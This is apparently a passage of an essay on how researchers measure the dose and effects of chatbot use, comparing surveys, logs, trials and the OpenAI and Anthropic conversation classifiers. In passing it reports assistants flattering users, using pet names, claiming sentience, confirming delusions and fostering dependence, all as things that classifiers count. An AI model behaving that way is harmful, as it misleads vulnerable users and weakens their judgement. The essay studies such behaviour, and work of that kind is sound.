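There is still little evidence on whether people can accurately describe their own use of an assistant. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is one of the few studies to compare the two directly. Voncken recruited people through Instagram and a company intranet. Ninety-three took the survey, and 24 also handed over their ChatGPT history (data donation). To protect their privacy, he didn't link the histories to the survey answers, so he compared the 24 histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents as separate groups.

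Voncken wrote the survey questions so that he could calculate the same quantities from the logs. A session, for example, was a conversation with no gap longer than 30 minutes.

| Measure | Survey group compared with log group |
|---|---|
| Sessions on a typical day | About the same |
| Minutes per session | About the same |
| Sessions per week | About 2.5 more |
| Typical prompt is a short paragraph (21–60 words) | 54 percentage points more common |
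| Typical prompt is one short sentence (up to 20 words) | 42 percentage points less common |
| Number of task categories, median | 2, against 4 in the logs |

On average, people were roughly right about how much they used ChatGPT, but they reported longer prompts and a narrower range of tasks than the logs showed. Coding and translation were each about 40 percentage points more common in the logs than in people's reports. Voncken suggests that people remember the prompts they worked on and forget the one-line follow-ups. That fits an earlier finding that adolescents estimated their time on Instagram more accurately than their time on Snapchat, which they used in shorter bursts.

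Matching averages don't show that individuals were accurate. If a light user and a heavy user swapped answers, the group average would stay the same. Without linked records, nobody can tell whether the correlation for ChatGPT is higher than the 0.38 for other media. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people. Voncken found that his 24 survey respondents broadly resembled the full survey sample in background, but that doesn't show who donated the logs. Programmers may have been more willing to go through the export procedure, which alone would put more coding in the logs.

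The finding about prompt length is firmer than the one about tasks, because a computer can count words without error. To sort prompts into tasks, Voncken used a classifier that compared each prompt with example phrases and passed borderline cases to a language model. He checked it against his own labels for 100 prompts, and it scored 0.63 on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrong and missed labels, where 1 is perfect. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts it labelled as brainstorming were correctly labelled. Such mistakes could add categories that a person never used. To guard against this, Voncken counted a category only if it covered at least five of a person's prompts and a tenth of the total, but a classifier that keeps making the same mistake could still pass that threshold. Classification errors may therefore explain part of the gap between two categories and four.

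### What a transcript adds

Media researchers had to reconstruct content from programme schedules and people's memories, whereas an assistant's log contains every word. A researcher who has B's transcript doesn't need to ask him how often the assistant agreed with him, or to link his usage to a separate record of content, because the same file records both. Minutes can still be useful as a predictor, but logs are no longer limited to them.

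The larger novelty is that a chat log includes the user's own messages, while a television meter records that the set was on. If B types "you're right, she never did listen", he has read the reply and taken something from it. If A pastes in a new error message, she has probably run the code. Such messages are evidence of attention and processing, which media researchers could previously get only by interrupting people or tracking their eyes. The evidence is incomplete, since B may read a reply closely and write nothing.

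Researchers can also misinterpret the same messages if they treat the whole transcript as the exposure. Suppose B's conversation has 40 messages, 20 from him and 20 from the assistant, and 18 of his and 4 of the assistant's are angry. B read 4 angry replies out of 20, a dose of 20%. Counting the whole transcript would raise that figure to 55%, because it would include B's own 18 angry messages, which are evidence of how he felt that night.

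## Do minutes, messages and days of use predict effects?

The amount of use is the easiest dose to measure well, because a server can count minutes, messages, sessions and days without relying on anyone's memory. It is less clear that the amount of use predicts anything. Three recent studies compared how much people used a chatbot with how they fared afterwards. More use was associated with worse outcomes in one study and slightly better outcomes in another, while in the third, conversation length had no detectable association with the main outcome.

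### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They enrolled 2,539 people, asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and analysed data from the 981 who finished.

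Participants were randomly assigned to type to the chatbot, talk to a neutral voice, or talk to a more engaging voice. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal subjects, such as what they felt grateful for, non-personal subjects, or anything they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

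The current abstract, under the slightly longer title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes, although both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

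The trial tested small doses. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, less than A's daily half-hour of debugging. B spent longer with his assistant in one night (210 minutes) than the average participant did in four weeks (about 149). The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports 31,857 conversations, about 32 per participant, or little more than one a day. The trial therefore can't show how an engaging voice affects someone who talks to it for two hours every evening.

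It could also have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each mode had 327 people. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average), and adjusting for people's starting scores would make detection more likely. Even then, the comparison would often miss a difference of 0.05.

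### The first version reported something else

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, did report effects of the conditions. Voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text chatbots did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

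Fang and colleagues don't explain the change in the revised abstract, but the statistics in the first version suggest a reason. Their mixed model, which allows for the same person answering week after week, showed no significant effect of the conditions. Their ordinary regression did show effects, but it had 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated. The study had only 981 people, so the regression appears to have counted each person about five times.

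Five answers from one person contain less information than answers from five people. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of ρ, then m answers from that person are worth

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

answers from different people. Loneliness changes slowly, so suppose that ρ is 0.8. Five answers are then worth 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. A regression that treats them as five separate people makes the margin of error for a condition about half as wide as it should be, and chance differences start to look like findings.

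The earlier claims still circulate. MIT Media Lab's research announcement, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, links voice modes to better wellbeing after brief use and worse outcomes after prolonged daily use. In July 2026, Fabes and colleagues cited the trial as evidence that mode and conversation type influence dependence.

### Why heavier use may not be the cause

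The trial randomly assigned which participants heard the engaging voice, but participants chose whether to stay for twenty minutes. Comparing heavy users with light users is therefore no better protected against confounding than an ordinary survey, even within a randomised trial.

Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries that found signs that loneliness and chatbot use each influence the other. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a trial helps, but it doesn't account for later events. For example, someone who loses a job in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also feel worse by the fourth.

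Dropout could also create the pattern. About 61% of the people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial didn't finish. If the unhappiest light users were especially likely to leave, the remaining light users would be happier than light users in general, and heavy use would look harmful by comparison.

Two of the four outcomes, problematic use and emotional dependence, describe a person's attachment to the chatbot, so it would be surprising if they were unrelated to the time people spent using it. The associations with loneliness and socialising are more informative.

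Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the average change over the four weeks doesn't show what chatbots do either. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) included comparison groups without a chatbot in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. For two weeks, their 296 first-year students each texted with a supportive chatbot, texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a brief journal entry. The chatbot didn't bring the same benefits as the fellow student. But their trial assigned the kind of contact, and a researcher would have to assign the number of minutes to learn its effect.

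### Minutes and messages can give different answers

"Amount of use" can refer to several different measures, even when the data come from a log. For participants who typed in the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues estimated minutes from their messages, so the two measures were almost certain to agree. Other studies recorded minutes and messages separately.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to one of three ways of setting goals for the next month. One group talked to "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's model Claude, another answered written questions on the same subjects, and the third just typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the researchers asked people how much progress they had made. Among the 323 people in the analysis, the Leon group averaged 3.45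 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.02 for the group that just typed in their goals, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The group that answered written questions did about as well as the Leon group, averaging 3.34.

On average, the 107 people in the chatbot group talked to Leon for 22 minutes and exchanged 49 messages. The researchers checked whether people who had longer conversations felt more accountable for their goals, had more specific goals, or later reported more progress. The table gives the correlations.

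| Measure of amount | Felt accountability | Specific goals | Progress after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Messages | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Minutes of use correlated with accountability and number of messages with specificity, but neither clearly correlated with progress. The evidence for this difference between minutes and messages is thin, because the analysis was exploratory and neither of the two larger correlations would be significant after a standard correction for testing six. With 107 people, the margin of error on the correlation between minutes and progress runs from about −0.10 to 0.28, so a modest association is quite possible. If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that Leon pressed people for dates and deliverables, which takes several exchanges, while a feeling of having made a promise to someone may depend more on time spent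 together.

The randomised comparison is stronger evidence that time alone is a poor measure. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the written questions, so both groups spent a similar time on similar subjects. Those who talked to Leon still felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable. The difference had almost vanished two weeks later, so the result also depends on when researchers measure it.

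### The study of Ash

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for four weeks. The study had no control group. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, a third received a stipend from it for the research, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from several organisations, including Slingshot.

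Users rated their lives, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days they had left home in the past week. All four measures improved, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. People often sign up for such an app at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat without it.

The researchers then tested four measures of amount, each in a separate model that adjusted for the user's starting score. The table shows how much of the remaining variation in each outcome each measure explained.

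| Measure of amount | Life satisfaction | Relationships | Sleep | Days out of the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.11% | 0.64% |
| Sessions | 0.97% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 0.76% |
| Minutes | 0.86% | 0.92% | 0.71% | 0.58% |
| Messages | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.22% |

The results in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the result in the last row is not. Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that returning regularly matters more than the number of messages. In their model, a user with ten more active days in the month had a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale.

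The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. Minutes predicted effects nearly as well as days did, and minutes measure amount at least as much as regularity. People who open the app on more days usually also spend more minutes on it, so separate models can't show which of the two matters, though a model that included both might have. The gap between days and messages is also smaller than it looks. Expressed as correlations, the figures for life satisfaction are about 0.10 for days and 0.05 for messages.

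Ash users averaged 69 minutes per session but sent only 24 messages, or about one every three minutes. Some were probably reading and thinking, and others may have left the app open while doing something else. The researchers capped each session at 120 minutes to limit idle time, but a minute on Ash may still contain less conversation than a minute in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

Message counts did predict one outcome, whether users felt that they and Ash were working towards the same goals. All four measures predicted it, explaining between 1.63% and 2.15% of the remaining variation. As in the goal-setting study, a measure of amount that seemed useless for predicting one outcome helped predict another.

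### People stop for a reason

Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this kind of data for decades. They usually measure dose in sessions, a more natural unit for therapy than for AI use because therapy sessions are scheduled and fairly standard in length. In *The dose–effect relationship in psychotherapy* (1986), Kenneth Howard and colleagues pooled earlier studies of more than 2,400 patients and estimated that about half had improved by the eighth session and about three-quarters by the 26th. More patients therefore improved in the first eight sessions than in the next eighteen, which looks like the diminishing returns from increasing a drug's dose.

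Michael Barkham and other psychotherapy researchers later offered a different explanation, the "good enough level" model. People improve at different speeds and stop when they feel well enough. The number of sessions is then partly a result of recovery:

sessions = improvement needed ÷ improvement per session

Suppose that four clients each need to improve by 12 points on some scale, and that the clinic allows at most 12 sessions.

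| Client | Improvement per session | Sessions attended | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 points | 4 | 12 points |
| Second | 1.5 points | 8 | 12 points |
| Third | 1 point | 12 | 12 points |
| Fourth | 0.5 points | 12 (the limit) | 6 points |

Every session helped every client, but the two who attended 12 sessions improved by 9 points on average, less than those who attended 4 or 8. A researcher who compared clients by number of sessions might conclude that long courses of therapy don't work. The model also produces Howard's flattening curve without diminishing returns, because each client improves at a steady rate and those who improve fastest leave first.

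Conversations with an assistant have the same problem. User A closes the window once her code works, so her longest sessions have the worst bugs. Someone who came to Leon with a clear goal might have needed ten minutes, and someone with a vague goal forty. If both left with a usable plan, session length would be unrelated to progress, even if every minute had helped.

People also stop using an app when it isn't helping them. If users who didn't benefit from Ash stopped using it, those with the most active days would be the ones it helped, and use would correlate with improvement. Van Swearingen and colleagues could include only people who answered the survey in the fourth week. These people were active on 17.7 days on average, compared with 12.4 in a random sample of users who were still using the app that week. Many people who gave up early are missing from the study.

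This could help explain why heavier use went with better outcomes for Ash and worse ones in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Ash users could leave when they lost interest. Trial participants had to complete their five minutes regardless, so use varied mostly because some people wanted more, which may be a sign that they had nobody else to talk to. The products, people and doses also differed, so stopping is only one possible explanation. A researcher could test it by asking people why they stopped and measuring the outcome every few days rather than only at the end.

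### Frequency, duration, intensity and spacing

In July 2026, Fabes and colleagues published the User-in-Context framework, which presents no new data. They argue for recording the frequency, duration, intensity and spacing of use because chatbots with a memory and their users adapt to each other. By the 500th interaction, the person has learned which phrasings work and the chatbot has recorded the person's preferences. The two may also have settled into routines, such as a greeting that always gets the same kind of reply.

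An interaction's place in the sequence therefore matters, as well as the total number of interactions. After 18 interactions, someone who is upset that the chatbot is unavailable may be reacting to a novelty, while the same distress after 800 suggests an established attachment. Two people in the same arm of a long trial may also no longer be using equivalent chatbots by the end, even if the company never updates the model.

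A single session can be enough to affect some outcomes. One conversation with Leon, 22 minutes long on average, produced a difference in reported progress two weeks later. Fabes and colleagues describe a single ten-minute session as a near-zero dose, and they are probably right when the aim is to study a relationship. The steering-vector trials mentioned earlier used both single conversations and four weeks of them for that reason.

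The four properties can easily vary independently. For example, two people might each spend 280 minutes with an assistant over four weeks, one by talking for ten minutes every evening and the other by talking for 140 minutes on each of two Saturdays.

| Property | Every evening | Two Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 28 sessions | 2 sessions |
| Duration of each session | 10 minutes | 140 minutes |
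| Longest gap between days of use | None | Up to 20 days |
| Intensity | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

The first three rows come from timestamps. The last row requires someone to decide what makes a conversation intense, and Fabes and colleagues don't define intensity. An analyst also has to decide when a session ends. Voncken's rule starts a new session after a 30-minute gap, so B's long night becomes two sessions if he takes 40 minutes to walk the dog.

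### What the amount of use is good for

Minutes are the right measure of dose when the harm comes from the time spent. Someone who talks to an assistant from one until three in the morning loses two hours of sleep whether the assistant flatters them or argues with them. Similarly, a teenager who spends an evening talking to it instead of seeing friends loses that time with them, whatever the conversation contains. For these effects, the time of day matters as much as the total, since two hours at lunchtime would not reduce sleep.

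Researchers can use days of use to study habit, and the gaps between those days to study whether an effect wears off. Message counts are harder to justify as a dose by themselves, because "thanks" and a page about a divorce each count as one message. They are useful mainly as a denominator, since a researcher who finds 30 flattering replies needs to know whether the user received 40 replies in total or 4,000.

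Trials need to measure the amount of use even when they study something else. A participant assigned to the engaging voice who opened the chatbot twice barely received that treatment. Reporting minutes and days of use also lets readers judge how widely a result applies. The null result in the MIT and OpenAI trial applies to people who used a chatbot for about five minutes a day, while the Ash users averaged almost two hours.

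## How do the laboratories' classifiers measure a conversation, and how accurate are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers that label millions of conversations to measure what users and assistants write, not just how long they spend on it. No employee has to read the transcripts, which protects users' privacy and keeps the cost down. Researchers can add up the labels to calculate a dose. The quality of that dose measurement depends on how often the labels are wrong and on the rules for adding them up.

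### OpenAI's 25 classifiers

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper to the MIT and OpenAI trial, describe a set of 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1. The classifiers look for "affective cues", meaning signs that emotion is shaping the conversation. For B's night with the assistant, they would work like this:

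1. Five top-level classifiers read the whole conversation and look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, doubts about self-worth, and dependence on the assistant. B's conversation would probably count as vulnerable.
2. Each of the other 20 classifiers, the sub-classifiers, belongs to one or more of these five themes. It runs only if at least one of its themes came up. Otherwise the program records a "no" without checking.
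3. Twelve sub-classifiers read the user's messages, for example to see whether B shares a problem or prefers the chatbot to people. Six read the assistant's messages and look for such things as pet names and claims to be sentient. Two read a user's message together with the reply, for example to see whether either side has proposed or accepted a title such as "girlfriend".
4. If a sub-classifier returns "yes" for any message, the whole conversation counts as a "yes".
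5. The user's score is the share of their conversations that count as a "yes".

This procedure ignores how often a behavior occurs within a conversation and how long the conversation is. A conversation with one "sweetie" counts the same as one with fifty. If B has one long conversation about his breakup and nine short ones about recipes, he scores 10% for sharing problems, the same as someone who mentions a money worry in one of ten short chats.

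Most conversations contain little emotion, so skipping the sub-classifiers when no theme comes up saves money. But it also makes the measure of the assistant's behaviour depend on the user's behaviour. If the assistant calls A "sweetie" while fixing her code, the pet-name classifier may never run, because nothing else in the conversation suggests loneliness or dependence.

Only the six classifiers for the assistant's messages measure exposure alone, so a researcher shouldn't add all 20 together into one dose.

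### Emotional use is concentrated in a few people

Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for real-time spoken conversation. One group was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses from the two groups. For this part of the study, the model classified each conversation in a single query rather than message by message.

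The researchers analysed only English conversations, and about 6,000 power users held more than 80% of theirs in English. For most labels, most of these users had none or fewer than 1% of their conversations labelled. In the top tenth of users the labels came up regularly, and for a few people they came up in more than half of all conversations. A high emotional dose was therefore unusual even among these heavy ChatGPT users, so a study that recruits a few hundred users at random will include hardly anyone who has had one.

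The classifier results also show confounding. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most labels appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, the assistant's text replies triggered the labels more often than even the engaging voice did. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

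### Anthropic's severity ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who's in Charge?* whether conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could weaken a person's judgement. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values.

They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales measure the potential for distortion. The other four measure "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but which the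 researchers expected to go along with it. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Scale | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
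| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to it as a master or a god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least a moderate level on one of the three distortion scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

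Authority projection is the only scale on which severe ratings outnumber moderate ones, and classifier errors may partly explain this. The label was meant for users who treat the assistant as their master. When Sharma and colleagues sorted the flagged conversations by type of relationship, the second most common type was the reverse, in which the user made the assistant address them as master.

A rating combines several things that a researcher might want to measure separately. The instructions tell the model to consider how often a problem occurs per 10 or 20 messages, how much is at stake, how confidently the assistant speaks, and whether the user pushes back. One overconfident reply about a medical condition can therefore get the same rating as a long run of flattery about something trivial. The user's behaviour alone can also raise the rating. If a user keeps demanding to know which car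 to buy, the conversation can be rated "mild" for value judgement even if the assistant responds appropriately every time.

### "Potential" and "actualised"

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what he did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure *potential*, meaning features of the conversation that could lead to distortion. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses her position.

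Disempowerment is *actualised* when the text contains evidence that it happened. If the assistant drafts B's furious message to his ex-partner, the conversation has action distortion potential. The distortion is actualised if B later writes that he sent the message and that it didn't sound like him.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such evidence in conversations with at least moderate potential. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised distortion of value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people can regret a message without telling the assistant, and people who have adopted a false belief don't usually know it's false.

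Reality distortion potential is closer to a dose than actualised distortion, which is an outcome. The two still overlap, because a severe rating for potential usually requires that the user rarely objects, and how often the user objects is partly a response to what the assistant wrote.

### OpenAI's weekly figures for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

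OpenAI distinguishes emotional reliance from healthy engagement. Its example of a concerning pattern is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. B's one night probably wouldn't qualify. The label already includes some of the harm, so a researcher couldn't use it as a dose to test whether ChatGPT damages relationships.

The two percentages together suggest that the flagged messages come from a small group of users. Suppose that every user sends 20 messages a week and that OpenAI counts a user if any one message is flagged. If 0.03% of messages were flagged at random, about 0.6% of users would be counted, four times the reported figure. The 20 messages are an assumption, but the result fits the concentration that Phang and colleagues found.

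OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. If a later estimate were twice as high, the cause could be a change in the users, the model or the classifier. The 0.15% is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's rates for attachment, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than people.

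### How well do the labels agree with people?

Phang and colleagues checked each of their classifiers against a small set of internal examples but didn't publish any accuracy figures. Their best evidence comes from the survey. Among about 400 respondents who mostly wrote in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered labels such as affection and support-seeking more often. The labels therefore reflect real differences between users, but a classifier that missed half of all cases could produce the same pattern.

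Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly in 260 cases (74.29%) and was one level off in 77, which put it within one level in 96.29% of cases. It was two or three levels off in the other 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly more exact matches (265) but also more errors of two or three levels (34).

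The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes answers that are one level off. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones. If Anthropic's rates for live traffic are roughly right, that program would score 99.9% on reality distortion, and one that always answered "none" would score 99.5%.

The test set was harder than live traffic. Sharma and colleagues took it from conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe. The 96% is hard to interpret because the validation appendix doesn't report how many human ratings fell at each level. If all four levels had been equally common, always answering "mild" would have scored only 75%, and 96% would be a good result. But the levels may well have been unequal, since a conversation included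 for severe attachment could be "none" on the other six scales. About one rating in four failed the stricter standard of exact agreement.

Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure false alarms for a rare label. If a classifier raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

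The screening step also misses cases. In a test on 5,000 of the submitted conversations, the screener dropped 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Because the test used Opus's ratings as the reference, that figure excludes any cases that both models missed. The evidence for the "actualised" labels is even weaker, because the researchers had only a handful of positive examples to refine them on.

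Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Sharma and colleagues used one labeller, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier is unlikely to match one person's labels more often than another expert would.

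*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, shows how much accuracy can differ between labels. One classifier sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Another looked for conversations in which the user was mainly "expressing" something rather than asking a question or delegating a task. It found 78% of the conversations that humans had labeled "expressing", but humans had given that label to only 35% of the conversations it flagged. In the validation sample, it therefore flagged about 2.2 times as many conversations as humans did (0.78 ÷ 0.35).

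This is because people usually mix the two, for example by mentioning that they're upset and then asking for help with a letter. The study sensibly treats its figure for expressing as an upper bound. Anyone who uses emotional labels without published accuracy figures should probably be at least as careful.

### Long conversations collect false alarms

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages. Under the rule that any flagged message counts for the whole conversation, the chance of wrongly flagging a conversation of n messages is

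1 − 0.99ⁿ

if the errors are independent. That is about 10% for 10 messages and 63% for 100. A's longest debugging session could easily have 100 messages, so it would probably count as affectionate even if nobody wrote an affectionate word. The label would then mostly measure the length of the conversation. A researcher who found that it predicted distress might only have found that distressed people have longer conversations.

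In practice, errors aren't independent. A classifier that misreads a user's irony once will probably misread it again, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations. The figure for 100 messages would therefore be lower than 63%, though it would still rise with the length of the conversation.

Phang and colleagues noticed this problem and worked out an adjustment. They assume that a standard conversation has K messages, and ask how likely it is that K messages drawn at random from the real conversation would include at least one flag. If the conversation has N messages, of which m are flagged, the score is

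1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. With K = 10, one flag in a 100-message conversation gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. The table shows what each way of counting would give, on average, for conversations in which every flag is a false alarm.

| Messages in the conversation | Any flagged message counts | Adjusted score, K = 10 | Share of messages flagged |
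|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

The adjustment makes the false alarms equal across lengths but doesn't remove them. Reporting the share of messages, as Fang and colleagues did for the same trial, also avoids the dependence on length and is simpler.

When Phang and colleagues adjusted the trial's scores for length, people who used ChatGPT more still triggered the labels more, though the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the rest. Length therefore explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it. Everywhere else, they report the unadjusted scores because those are easier to interpret.

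Neither the adjusted score nor the share of messages measures cumulative dose. Someone who gets ten pet names in 100 messages has received more of them than someone who gets one in ten messages, though the share is the same. To estimate the cumulative dose, a researcher could count the flagged messages and subtract the expected number of false alarms.

### Most flags for a rare feature can be wrong

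A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it does not flag. Suppose that severe reality distortion potential is present in 0.076% of conversations, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, both of which are very good. In a million conversations, the results would be as follows.

| | Truly severe | Not severe | Total |
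|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 1,683 flags, or 41%, are correct. The classifier would also make the problem look more than twice as common as it is.

Suppose a researcher now compares the distress of people with and without a flag. If the errors have nothing to do with distress, the difference that she finds is

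true difference × (share of flagged cases that are severe − share of unflagged cases that are severe)

The second share is less than one in 10,000, so the measured difference would be about 0.41 of the true difference. A true gap of 5 points on a distress scale would appear as about 2 points. To detect it, she would need roughly six times as many people as with perfect labels (1 ÷ 0.41² ≈ 6).

Classification errors related to distress can create a false association, as they can in self-reports of screen time. Suppose severe conversations have no effect and people average 10 points, but those the classifier flags wrongly tend to write in a desperate tone and average 14. If 41% of flags are correct, the flagged group would average 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 14, or about 12.4, and the researcher would report a 2.4-point effect that doesn't exist. This is a real risk with emotional labels, because the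 text used to judge whether the assistant is feeding a delusion also shows how upset the user sounds.

Anthropic's classifier flagged 760 conversations per million for this label, so its specificity is at least 99.92%, even if every flag was wrong. But the share of flags that are right could still be almost anything. At a specificity of 99.95%, about 500 of the 760 flags would be wrong and 34% would be right. At 99.99%, about 100 would be wrong and 87% would be right. The quickest way to find out would be for people to read a few hundred of the flagged conversations.

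### Correction with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers can often correct for a classifier's errors if people label some of the conversations by hand. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several ways to do this. Using only the hand-labelled conversations gives an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error. Replacing the classifier's labels with human ones wherever they exist narrows the margin but leaves most of the bias in place. A better method is to estimate the classifier's average error from the hand-labelled sample and subtract it from the result for the whole dataset.

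The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it calculates

corrected average = machine's average on the unlabelled data + average of (human label − machine label) on the hand-labelled sample

For example, suppose a classifier finds flattery in 30% of 100,000 replies. People then label a further 500 replies chosen at random and find flattery in 24% of them, while the classifier finds it in 31% of the same replies. The classifier's figure is 7 points too high on the labelled replies, so the corrected figure for the 100,000 is 30 − 7 = 23%.

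If the classifier got 9% of the 500 replies wrong, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the hand labels alone. Getting the smaller margin without the classifier would take about 1,070 hand labels instead of 500. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that weights the classifier's labels. The corrected average stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the classifier is biased, though a poor classifier saves less hand labelling.

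Researchers can calculate how many hand labels a study needs before they start, using formulas from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). It also helps to keep the classifier's probabilities. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using full probabilities instead of only the most likely label can affect how precise the corrected estimate is. A system like EmoClassifiersV1, which returns only yes, no or unsure, would give the same "yes" to a reply with a 55% chance of being flattery and one with a 99% chance.

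No single correction is always best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning. Both had little bias on large datasets. Design-based supervised learning often removed more of the bias, but its performance varied more between datasets.

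Classifier errors are harder to handle when researchers use the labels to measure a dose than when they use them to estimate an average, because the dose label determines which people they compare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines this problem. Researchers can easily measure false alarms by reading a sample of the small flagged group, but misses are hard to measure because they are scattered through a much larger group. In the study's application, correcting the misses removed all of the bias, while correcting the false alarms removed none.

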